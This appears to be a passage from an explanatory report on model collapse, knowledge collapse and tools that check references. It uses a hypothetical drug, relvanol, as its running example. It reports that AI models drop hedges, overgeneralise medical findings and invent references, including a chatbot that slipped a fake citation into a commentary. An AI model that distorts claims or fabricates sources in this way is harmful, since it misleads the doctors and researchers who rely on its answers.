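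These games are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses in real work would be as large. However, a small experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) had a similar result. A 1.5-billion-parameter model read a long document in pieces and then had to recall 12 facts from it. When it repeatedly replaced its notes with a new summary, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it summarised most often. When it kept the original pieces and looked up the relevant ones at the end, it recalled about 95%.

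The practical rule is to write each new summary from the source or the full record, not from the last summary. This takes more reading. Over eight steps, a writer who rereads everything each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 records, while a writer who sees only the latest reads eight. Yan and colleagues offer a compromise for AI systems that search in several rounds. The system writes a short conclusion after each round, adds it to a list and never rewrites the earlier ones. By the fourth round, this used about 65% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than carrying everything forward, with some loss of accuracy. The method prevents later rounds from distorting earlier conclusions, but anything a conclusion left out stays missing unless the system goes back to the document.

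Going back to the source also doesn't prevent the losses that occur in a single summary. Each round of summarizing removed half of the remaining hedges in the library article, so a model that reads the relvanol trial itself may still turn "may help to prevent" into "prevents". It needs both access to such details and an instruction to keep them. A chatbot that followed the rule would use the review's sentence to look up the trial report, where it could find both the hip surgery and the kidney exclusion. If the report is behind a paywall, the chatbot will get only the abstract, which doesn't mention kidneys.

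## What happens when models are trained on text written by models

A website may publish the chatbot's answer about relvanol, and a developer may later collect that page to train a new model. The new model then learns about the trial partly from an earlier model's account of it. Over many rounds, this can lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety. Researchers disagree about how likely collapse is, largely because they assume different things about what happens to the older, human-written data.

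### A bell curve fitted to its own output

Suppose each model in a series has only to generate realistic blood pressure readings. The real readings follow a bell curve with an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of them lie between 115 and 145. The first model takes 100 real readings, calculates their average and variance (the square of the standard deviation), and draws 100 new readings from a bell curve with those values. The second model does the same with the first model's readings, and so on.

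Any 100 readings lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one. If the model adds up the squared distances from the sample's average and divides by *n*, the number of readings, its estimate of the variance is therefore slightly too low on average. The shortfall recurs in every round, so after *t* rounds

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ.

With 100 readings per round, the variance is 99% of the original after one round and about 37% after 100 rounds, by which point the standard deviation has fallen from 15 to about 9.

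Rare cases decline proportionally more than common ones. At the original width, about one reading in 740 is above 175. At the new width, if the average is still 130, about one in 2.8 million is. Readings above 145 fall by only about two-thirds, from 16% to 5%.

Statisticians usually correct the shortfall by dividing by *n* − 1, which keeps the expected variance at its original level. But it stays there only because the variance grows a lot in a few runs. In a typical run, the variance would still fall to about 36% of its original level after 100 rounds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

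The average also wanders, because each model inherits the last one's sampling error and adds its own. In the example with division by *n*, the average would typically be about 12 points from the true value after 100 rounds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the distance between model and reality grows without limit in the proof because of this wandering. A fully collapsed model would give nearly the same reading every time, and that reading would probably be wrong.

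Larger samples slow this down. The expected variance halves after 69 rounds with 100 readings per round, but only after about 690,000 rounds with a million readings per round. Simulations in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) suggest that models can avoid collapse if the sample grows fast enough from round to round.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues call the error in this example statistical approximation error, which arises because every sample is finite. They name two other types of error. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, for example when someone fits a single bell curve to readings with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

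Sampling error does more damage to separate facts than to points on a curve. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions that the relvanol trial excluded patients with kidney disease, and the next model learns from 1,000 pages drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that none of those pages mentions it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none does, no later model can recover the fact from generated text alone. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

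They also tested a small language model, OPT-125M, by training it further on Wikipedia articles and then, in repeated rounds, on its own continuations of them. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second version of the experiment, they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round, and performance fell only slightly. The two versions also differed in the amount of training, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference. Schaeffer and colleagues report that even without those articles, the error rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is a real loss, but the jackrabbit passage makes it look much worse than it was.

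### Replacing old data and keeping it

In the bell curve example, each model sees only the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what changes if the old data stay in the training set. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* examples, and random noise with variance *σ*² affects every example. If each round's data replace the old data, the expected error of the *n*th model is

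*E*ₙ = *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*,

a result they took from earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. If the data accumulate, it is

*E*ₙ = *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *π*²/6. With 10 inputs, 100 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.11. After 100 rounds it is 11.2 with replacement and 0.18 with accumulation.

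The sum has a limit because each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the last. The batch from round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/*i*² to the squared error. The limit is about 1.64, so accumulation can still leave the squared error about 64% higher than with real data alone.

More data alone does not limit the multiplier. If each model's training set is as large as the accumulated one but comes entirely from the model just before it, the multiplier is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows slowly but has no limit.

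The formulas assume independent inputs with equal variance and more examples than inputs. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of statistical models. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proved that accumulation works only under certain conditions. When these fail, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even with the original data still in the training set.

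Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained each later model either only on stories generated by its predecessor or on those stories plus all the earlier data. The table shows the error in predicting held-out original stories, where lower is better.

| Model | First model | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced |
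|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The models with accumulated data probably improved because they had larger training sets and trained for longer. To control for this, the researchers trained GPT-2 on equally large sets of purely generated stories. The fourth model's error was 2.18, still well above the first model's, so the original stories did matter.

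However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those originals in the vocabulary of a small child, so the texts contained few rare facts to lose. In a separate test on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Error can therefore stay nearly stable while less common details disappear.

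### A fixed training budget

Accumulating data makes each training set larger than the last, which no developer can keep doing indefinitely. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a compromise in which the pool of real and generated data keeps growing, but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of it. If each round adds as much generated data as there was real data at the start, only about 1% of the sample is real after 100 rounds.

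Across five kinds of task, including language modelling, the error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement. It usually levelled off, but nobody had proved by 2025 that it must.

For full accumulation, they did find an exact result for the bell curve. If each model estimates the variance with division by one less than the number of readings, the expected variance settles at

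original variance × sin(*π*/√*n*)/(*π*/√*n*).

With 100 readings per round, that is 98.4% of the original. The average would typically end up about 2 points from the true value, so keeping the old readings prevents nearly all of the damage in this example.

Kazdan and colleagues also varied the mix of real and generated examples when they trained Gemma 2 2B to follow instructions. With about 1,000 real examples or fewer, adding a similar number of generated ones helped a little. With more real examples, generated ones almost always made the model worse. Removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the real data.

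### When one percent is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion, that even 1% of synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model, can cause collapse. They also studied linear regression, but in their version the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule. With *N* training examples in total, a synthetic share *p*, and *c*² measuring how wrong the rule is, the error for a large training set is roughly

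*E* ≈ *σ*²*d*/*N* + *p*²*c*².

More data can make the first term arbitrarily small, but not the second. They call this collapse because larger training sets eventually stop helping.

The remaining error can be tiny, however. When *p* is 1%, the second term is one ten-thousandth of *c*². With 10 inputs and both *σ*² and *c*² equal to 1, it would take 100,000 examples for the first term to fall to that level. With a synthetic share of 25%, the first term would match the second at about 160 examples. So a small synthetic share matters mainly when the training set is huge, as it is for language models.

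In their own language experiment, with GPT-2 on simple stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the model's improvement. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but did not observe this.

These conclusions are easier to reconcile than they sound because they answer different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data can remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and the other called it evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

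### A single real data point

One real data point may be enough to prevent collapse, but the outcome depends on the model and the data, according to *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025). King's College London's announcement of the result, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), made the problem seem much smaller by saying that as little as one data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases".

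The researchers studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. In each round, the model generates a large number of samples, and the researchers may add a few real observations before fitting the model again. Even one real observation among a million samples can matter, because generating more samples weakens its pull but also reduces the random drift in each round. The balance between the two stays the same over many rounds, however many samples the model generates.

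One of the paper's examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of falls on a ward each month. Without real data, the model ends up generating only zeros. Adding one real count per round prevents this collapse, but the model still doesn't settle on the true average. If that average is 4, the paper's formula implies that the fitted value keeps fluctuating around 4 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is as imprecise as an estimate from two real counts.

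Jangjoo and colleagues also warn that the models they analysed operate under very different conditions from large neural networks. King's College London says there is similar evidence for one simple type of neural network, and that the team hopes to test larger ones.

### How developers train models

Full replacement is the least realistic of these settings, because the existing web is still available when developers train a new model. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and both sets presumably contained much of the same human text. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) examined what developers had disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models and concluded that sampling from an accumulating pool best describes current practice. The evidence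 is thin for recent models because developers have published little about their training data since 2023.

Total collapse would also take a very long time. In the simplest model with separate facts, the expected number of rounds before collapse is proportional to the amount of data, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. This is less reassuring for obscure facts, because a web of a quadrillion tokens may still contain only two pages that mention the kidney exclusion, and a sample can easily miss both. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases, though they don't know how many or how fast.

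Models also learn from text that other companies' models wrote. Vu and colleagues found that this can teach a model concepts missing from its own training data, but can also make different models more alike. That would add to the similarity between models already reported in the papers they cite.

Most of these experiments leave out the filtering that developers use to remove pages that look like spam or nonsense, and Kazdan and colleagues call their own tests pessimistic for that reason. Developers also use synthetic text deliberately. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* to find out when this helps. With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary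 pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone did not bring this speedup. Training only on newly written "textbooks" gave clearly worse results on many kinds of text, and models trained on mixtures with a high share of these textbooks showed some signs of collapse.

These models went through only one round of training on synthetic text, and the largest had three billion parameters. Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, which is weak evidence of whether the rephrased pages kept every qualification. A page about relvanol could become clearer and easier to learn from while losing the words "after hip surgery". The developers of the Phi models, who pioneered the textbook approach, have acknowledged that it may weaken factual grounding and cause models to invent more content.

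### AI text on the web and signs of damage

The amount of AI-written text that could enter training data by accident is growing quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the latest rate, the share would reach half of all pages in late 2029.

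The estimate corrects for the known error rates of AI detectors. But it counts pages rather than words, and a person may have written most of a page that was edited with AI. It also describes the web before filtering, so the share of AI text in a developer's training set could be much lower, or higher if the developer adds synthetic text.

There is no clear evidence that training on AI text has damaged deployed models. Kang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that catastrophic failures were "not yet widespread". In Topaz and colleagues' test, models released in 2026 invented fewer references than average, although AI text had been spreading for three years. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. Training on machine summaries might cause this, but so could training on people's preferences, and outsiders can't tell which without access to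 the training data. The most likely early damage is the loss of rarely mentioned facts, which would hardly affect average scores on common tasks.

### A stable model can still be wrong

All these experiments measure how well a model matches its original data, whether or not those data are true. Suppose nine in ten pages about relvanol say that it prevents falls and one in ten describes the trial correctly. A model that reproduces this mixture perfectly has not collapsed, but it will usually give the wrong answer.

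If the model did collapse, the majority version would probably survive. In the simple model of separate facts, Shumailov and colleagues showed that a version's chance of ending up as the only one left equals its original share. The correct account would therefore have a 10% chance of replacing the false one and a 90% chance of disappearing. Collapse tends to remove minority accounts, whether they are true or false, and the careful description of a trial is often a minority account.

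Keeping the old data is also a weaker defence against errors that all point the same way. The limit of *π*²/6 depends on random errors, which partly cancel. Models' errors in summaries often don't cancel, as ChatGPT-4o's tendency to broaden medical findings showed. If each round of generated text shifts a claim by the same amount *b*, the same regression model gives a total shift with accumulated data of

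*b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

This is about 1.9*b* after 10 rounds and 4.2*b* after 100, compared with 9*b* and 99*b* when new data replace the old. Accumulating data greatly slows the shift, but the sum has no upper limit. In practice, the shift would stop once the claim was as broad as it could plausibly be.

Some false statements will spread less easily than others. Models rarely repeat the particular invented references already in print, so training on papers that contain them may teach models to invent references more than it spreads individual ones. A simple sentence such as "relvanol prevents falls" is much easier to learn and repeat, and it would also pass a filter for spam and bad writing.

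Dohmatob and colleagues calculated how much weight a developer should give to synthetic data that follow a wrong rule. With enough real data, the best weight is close to zero. To use this result, a developer would have to identify which pages a model had written. Human-written pages with the same mistake would still count as real data, because "real" in this research means only that a model did not write them.

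## Whether easy answers shrink the stock of shared knowledge

Training on AI text could damage what models retain of people's writing, and people may also add less to that writing. Suppose the family doctor doubts the review's one sentence on relvanol and reads the trial report. She learns that the trial would have excluded her patient, which settles her own problem. She may also warn a colleague, correct the Wikipedia article on the drug or write to the journal that published the review. If she takes the chatbot's answer instead, she saves an hour but doesn't learn about the exclusion, so she can't pass it on to other doctors.

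A doctor reads a trial to help her patient, with hardly any thought of the benefit to other doctors. Once AI gives her a good enough answer, she has little reason to read on, even if her corrections would have been worth more to others than the hour was to her. Fetzer's *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop* describes this as a weaker incentive to retrace the steps that produced the knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) makes a philosophical version of the argument, that people who rely on dependable answers lose their grasp of why those answers are true.

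### A toy version

Suppose a field's shared knowledge *K* loses 5% a year as it goes out of date, and each unit of effort *e* adds one unit:

*K*ₜ₊₁ = 0.95*K*ₜ + *e*.

In this toy model, the stock stops changing when *e* = 0.05*K*, so one unit of effort a year supports a stock of 20. If AI halves the effort, the stock eventually settles at 10. It is still at 16 after ten years, so early measurements would understate the eventual loss.

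Halving the effort halves the stock it can support, but the stock does not collapse. The outcome is different if effort depends on the stock, for example because people get more out of studying a field in which a lot is already known. Suppose people put in 0.05 units of effort for every unit of stock, which just keeps the stock steady. If AI halves that rate, the stock shrinks by 2.5% a year indefinitely.

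### When knowledge collapses in the economists' model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this kind of feedback in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Each person in the model makes two guesses, one about general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and one about their own situation, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. Effort improves the second guess and, as a by-product, adds a little to the general knowledge that later generations share. AI gives advice only about the person's own situation. Effort is therefore more worthwhile when there is more general knowledge to draw on, and less worthwhile when AI advice is available.

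The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is the precision of the community's best estimate, or one divided by its variance. If *E* is everyone's total effort and *c* is what each unit of it contributes, then

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *cE*ₜ) + *Σ*²,

where *Σ*² measures how much the world changes from one period to the next. New diseases and treatments make old knowledge less useful, so the stock can vanish even if every book survives. This suits medicine or finance better than mathematics, where a proof does not expire.

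Whether the stock of shared knowledge, *X*, can collapse depends on the elasticity *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which people reduce their effort when the benefit from a little more effort falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When the stock is very small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to *X*². The benefit from a little more effort is proportional to √*X*, so people choose effort proportional to *X* raised to the power *ε*/2. As the stock shrinks, this falls faster than *X*² if *ε* is above 4. If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. People's effort falls only to half if *ε* is 2, so the stock recovers, but it falls to an eighth if *ε* is 6, so the stock keeps shrinking.

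| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Above zero, but smaller the more accurate the AI |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | High or zero, depending on the starting stock |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Zero, whatever the starting stock |

An elasticity of 4 means that effort reacts very strongly to its payoff. A 10% fall in the payoff would cut effort by about a third (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the real elasticity, but they note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less elastic. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of shared knowledge approaches zero only as the AI's accuracy grows without limit.

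Even without a collapse in general knowledge, better AI can leave people worse off. Each improvement in advice helps less than the one before, while each loss of general knowledge hurts more as the stock shrinks. Under a mild technical condition, welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having a regulator add noise to AI advice or, if the stock of knowledge is already too low, block the advice until people have rebuilt that stock. Sharing knowledge among more people always helps in the model, though with steeply diminishing returns.

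The bleakest result also assumes that advice is worthless to people without general knowledge. In a collapse, the AI's advice remains as accurate as ever, but nobody has the general knowledge to use it. This assumption seems too strong, because a chatbot that correctly told the doctor not to give relvanol to this patient would help him even if she had forgotten all her pharmacology.

### How the edges disappear in Peterson's model

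Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models the range of things people know about, whereas the economists' model concerns how much they know. He represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common views in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. A full sample is like reading a whole book, and an AI sample is like reading a two-paragraph summary of it. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

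Unlike a model trained on whatever data its developers choose, these people can correct the shared picture. They earn more when their sample moves it closer to the truth, so samples from its neglected edges become valuable. But they estimate each kind of sample's value from past rewards, and they may update those estimates too slowly.

Peterson measures the gap between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With no discount on AI samples, the gap was 0.09. It rose to 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. (Peterson describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, but his figures make it about 4.4 times.)

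These results depend on two settings. The AI samples came from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excluded more than 40% of the distribution. When the cutoff was two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Also, every ten rounds, a new generation treated the existing public picture as the full range of knowledge. Without this turnover, people lost only the edges that the AI left out, and the narrowing did not get worse over time. Peterson suggests that the generations could also represent steps in a chain of AI summaries, where each writer treats the previous summary as the whole subject.

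### Contributions to public sites

Programmers have long posted questions and answers on the website Stack Overflow, where others can find them. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the number of questions there fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, according to a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) cite the study in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal of the economists' model.

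This is good evidence for the first step in the economists' model, in which people who get private answers contribute less in public. It is weaker evidence that the stock of shared knowledge is shrinking, because the old answers are still online and the site may have already answered some of the missing questions. Kallel and El Louadi add that the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis. The study also doesn't test the rest of the feedback loop, in which a poorer stock discourages further effort.

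Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia that two of them co-wrote. It found that people read and wrote articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. A decline concentrated in those areas fits the model better than a general decline would, but this study too measures activity, not knowledge.

### Diversity of ideas

Testing Peterson's model requires evidence about variety. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examined 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They suspected a loop in which models learn people's views and repeat them, and people take the repetition as independent confirmation. In their mathematical model of this loop, with one AI and 100 users, everyone becomes locked into a false belief if the users and the AI each give the other's view more than a tenth of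 the weight they give their own.

They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. For the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

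Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different things. The result fits Peterson's model only loosely, because he attributes narrowing to easy access, and a new version need not make access easier. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor measure of what they know.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and repeating each 50 times. In eight open model families, they compared base models with versions trained further to act as assistants. The assistant versions named renewable energy far more often and mentioned social, political and alternative economic approaches less. Answers about poverty shifted in a similar way, with more about universal basic income and fewer about reforming landlordship.

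Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy became "almost 50 times more likely" to appear, but this figure is an odds ratio of about 45 between large assistant models and smaller base models. An increase from 20% of answers to 92%, for example, could produce that ratio.

The study supports Peterson's assumption that AI favours the middle of the distribution. But many of the prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence, which invites a popular answer. The study also used base models as its comparison, and people wouldn't otherwise consult those. Peter and colleagues cite a study with a more relevant comparison, in which answers from 27 models contained a narrower set of claims than basic web searches. Neither study measured whether people reading the answers ended up knowing about fewer things.

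ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, kept more of the variety. Theory offers some support for specialised systems too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every environment they model, and that replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

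Narrowing can also spread through human writers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes someone who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article without its help. An AI detector would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films. Writers who all rely on Google's top results cause the same narrowing without AI, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

### What could keep the stock growing

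Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself, such as AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, which are available to every biologist. Kallel and El Louadi say the economists' model rules this out, but they overlook an extension in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. In that version, the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it.

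Their objection still holds in a narrower form. The extension keeps AI's contribution fixed while its advice improves, but the same progress may improve both. If AI's discoveries grow fast enough, they could outweigh the effort that its advice replaces. This is easiest to imagine where a computer can check the result, as with mathematical proofs. It is harder to imagine for a question such as whether relvanol is safe for people with weak kidneys, because somebody has to test the drug on patients.

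AI could also make contributing easier. It might help the doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report, or help a programmer turn a quick fix into instructions for others, but making writing easier doesn't give a busy doctor a reason to write. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a related possibility, that AI gets better at pooling what people learn. Very accurate advice still drives the stock towards zero unless pooling improves fast enough, and the more elastic people's effort is, the faster pooling has to improve.

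A third possibility is that people use the time they save to work on harder problems and share what they find. Workplace studies show that AI helps people finish tasks faster, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that these studies measure private productivity, not contributions to public knowledge. If people systematically put the saved time into such contributions, the model's central mechanism would fail.

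Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model's fixed categories of knowledge leave no room for new skills, such as judging a machine's output. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, notes that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that adding them would change its results on stability. In Peterson's model, by contrast, the arrival of new generations makes the narrowing progressive. The effect of new generations presumably depends on whether older people pass on what the newcomers would otherwise miss.

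In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi treat the long series of such alarms as a reason to doubt new ones, but they concede that AI, unlike writing, can replace the reasoning as well as store the result. Not every old alarm was false. Peterson mentions the twelfth-century scholar Yeh Meng-te, who complained that the spread of books had led people to stop comparing texts and to repeat errors. Some modern scholars copy misprints from one another's reference lists, which supports his complaint.

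Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that anyone could enforce a limit on AI accuracy, since no developer wants to make its product worse and a general limit would need international agreement. They prefer to strengthen the institutions that collect and check human knowledge. In the economists' model, this would help whatever the elasticity is.

To measure the elasticity, they propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting each team's public contributions. This would be useful, but they define elasticity as how effort responds to AI's accuracy, while the critical value of 4 refers to how effort responds to its payoff, so the two numbers are not interchangeable. They also propose checking whether AI advice gets worse in fields that have lost shared knowledge, which they call the model's most distinctive prediction. That prediction comes from their own simplified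 version, because the original keeps the accuracy of the advice fixed.

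## Tools that check references and record where text came from

Software could do much of the checking that people skip. For the doctor's answer about relvanol, it would have to check whether the review behind the link exists, whether the review supports the sentence, and where the sentence came from. Current tools are useful for finding invented references but less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim. They can rarely trace a sentence once someone has copied it.

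### How a reference checker works

Suppose a manuscript cites an invented trial by Larsen and colleagues, "Effect of relvanol on falls in older adults: a randomised trial". Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free web tool that would handle it as follows. The tool strips out formatting commands and separates the title, authors, journal and year. It then asks Crossref, a registry of more than 140 million works, for the three closest records and compares their titles with the cited one. For titles *a* and *b*,

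similarity = 1 − lev(*a*, *b*)/max(|*a*|, |*b*|),

where lev(*a*, *b*) is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one title into the other, and the denominator is the length of the longer title.

Suppose the closest record is a real paper, "Effect of relvanol on sleep in older adults: a randomised trial". Without spaces and punctuation, both titles have 52 letters. Turning "falls" into "sleep" takes five changes, so the similarity is 1 − 5/52, or 90%. A checker that compared only titles might accept the invented trial.

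CheckIfExist also compares surnames and subtracts 50 points if none match, which leaves the invented trial with 40 out of 100 before further penalties. A low score or a mismatch makes the tool search two more catalogues, in case Crossref's record is incomplete. The score depends heavily on how a tool weights each field. *Hallucination Detector* describes a tool in which the title counts for 60% of the score, the authors for 25% and the journal for 15% (*Hallucination Detector* (2026)). With the same title similarity, no matching authors and the right journal, the invented trial would score 69.

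A person should settle the doubtful cases. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, software flagged 225 references, most of which had a real title but inconsistent authors, and another 239 whose titles it could not find. The researchers removed those with a credible publication record, and a second reviewer searched for the rest in databases, on publishers' pages and on the web. They counted a reference as invented only if repeated searches failed and it contained verifiably false details.

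### Why most flags can be false alarms

Invented references are rare, so even an accurate checker can flag more real references than invented ones. The table shows the expected results of checking 100,000 references if 0.27% are invented, which is the estimate for PubMed Central in the audit of 111 million references. The checker in this example catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones.

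| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 257 | 13 | 270 |
| Real | 997 | 98,733 | 99,730 |
| Total | 1,254 | 98,746 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in five is correct. The checker is still useful, because a person has to look at 1,254 references instead of 100,000. But an editor who automatically rejected every paper with a flag would reject the work of many honest authors. If errors are independent, a paper with 40 real references has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

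Current tools often have error rates well above 1%. Badalova and Mayr ran five checkers on 104 references. The checkers caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 references with problems, but also flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones. The test used only three documents, and some of the errors arose when software misread references in PDFs.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on a larger set of 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the correct ones, and the commercial detector GPTZero flagged 1,358. The researchers' own system flagged only 149 (5%) and caught 95% of the faulty ones. Three-quarters of its flags were right in this test, where 14% of the references were faulty. If only 0.27% were faulty, about one flag in 21 would be right. Tidy test data can also make a checker look better than it is. GPT-5.2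 raised no false alarms on a second set of 3,586 correct references, taken from official bibliographic records.

False alarms from reference checkers can make invented references look more common than they are. İlter's first audit of AI surveys failed to find 17% of their references. İlter (2026) rechecked the same 50 surveys in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* and found that none of the 939 references the first audit had classed as phantoms was invented. The new audit read the references from the surveys' source files instead of PDFs and found 13 invented ones among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of those nine.

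Running the check on submitted manuscripts helps, since Grounded AI says it flags about ten times as many problem citations there as in published papers. If 2.7% of references in submissions were invented, the checker in the table would be right about 72% of the time when it flagged one. In September 2026 the company announced that editors who use the submission system ScholarOne would see its results there (Hansen (2026), in *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis*). The announcement gives no error rates. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles with doubtful references back to their authors, who are well placed to resolve a false alarm.

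### What it would cost to check everything

The optimistic case is that machines can check every reference, which people never did. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about $0.04 each. At that price, scanning a year's roughly seven million scholarly publications would cost about $280,000. The time people spend resolving false flags would cost more. If a paper has 40 references and 1% are falsely flagged, it would have 0.4 false flags on average, which is two minutes' work at five minutes per flag. This adds up to about 230,000 hours across seven million papers, but two minutes per paper is not much to ask of an author or editor.

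Careful people also miss errors that a machine might catch. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, described one he missed in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"). A chatbot that he was using to polish a commentary added an invented reference. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and had checked them all, but he missed this one, and the journal's editor noticed it.

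### Court cases and web addresses

Court citations are harder to check because the free catalogues have gaps. Liu and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark, LePhantomCite, from 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and put errors into half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided. The errors included cases that do not exist, names that belong to another case, wrong page numbers, misquotations and false accounts of a decision.

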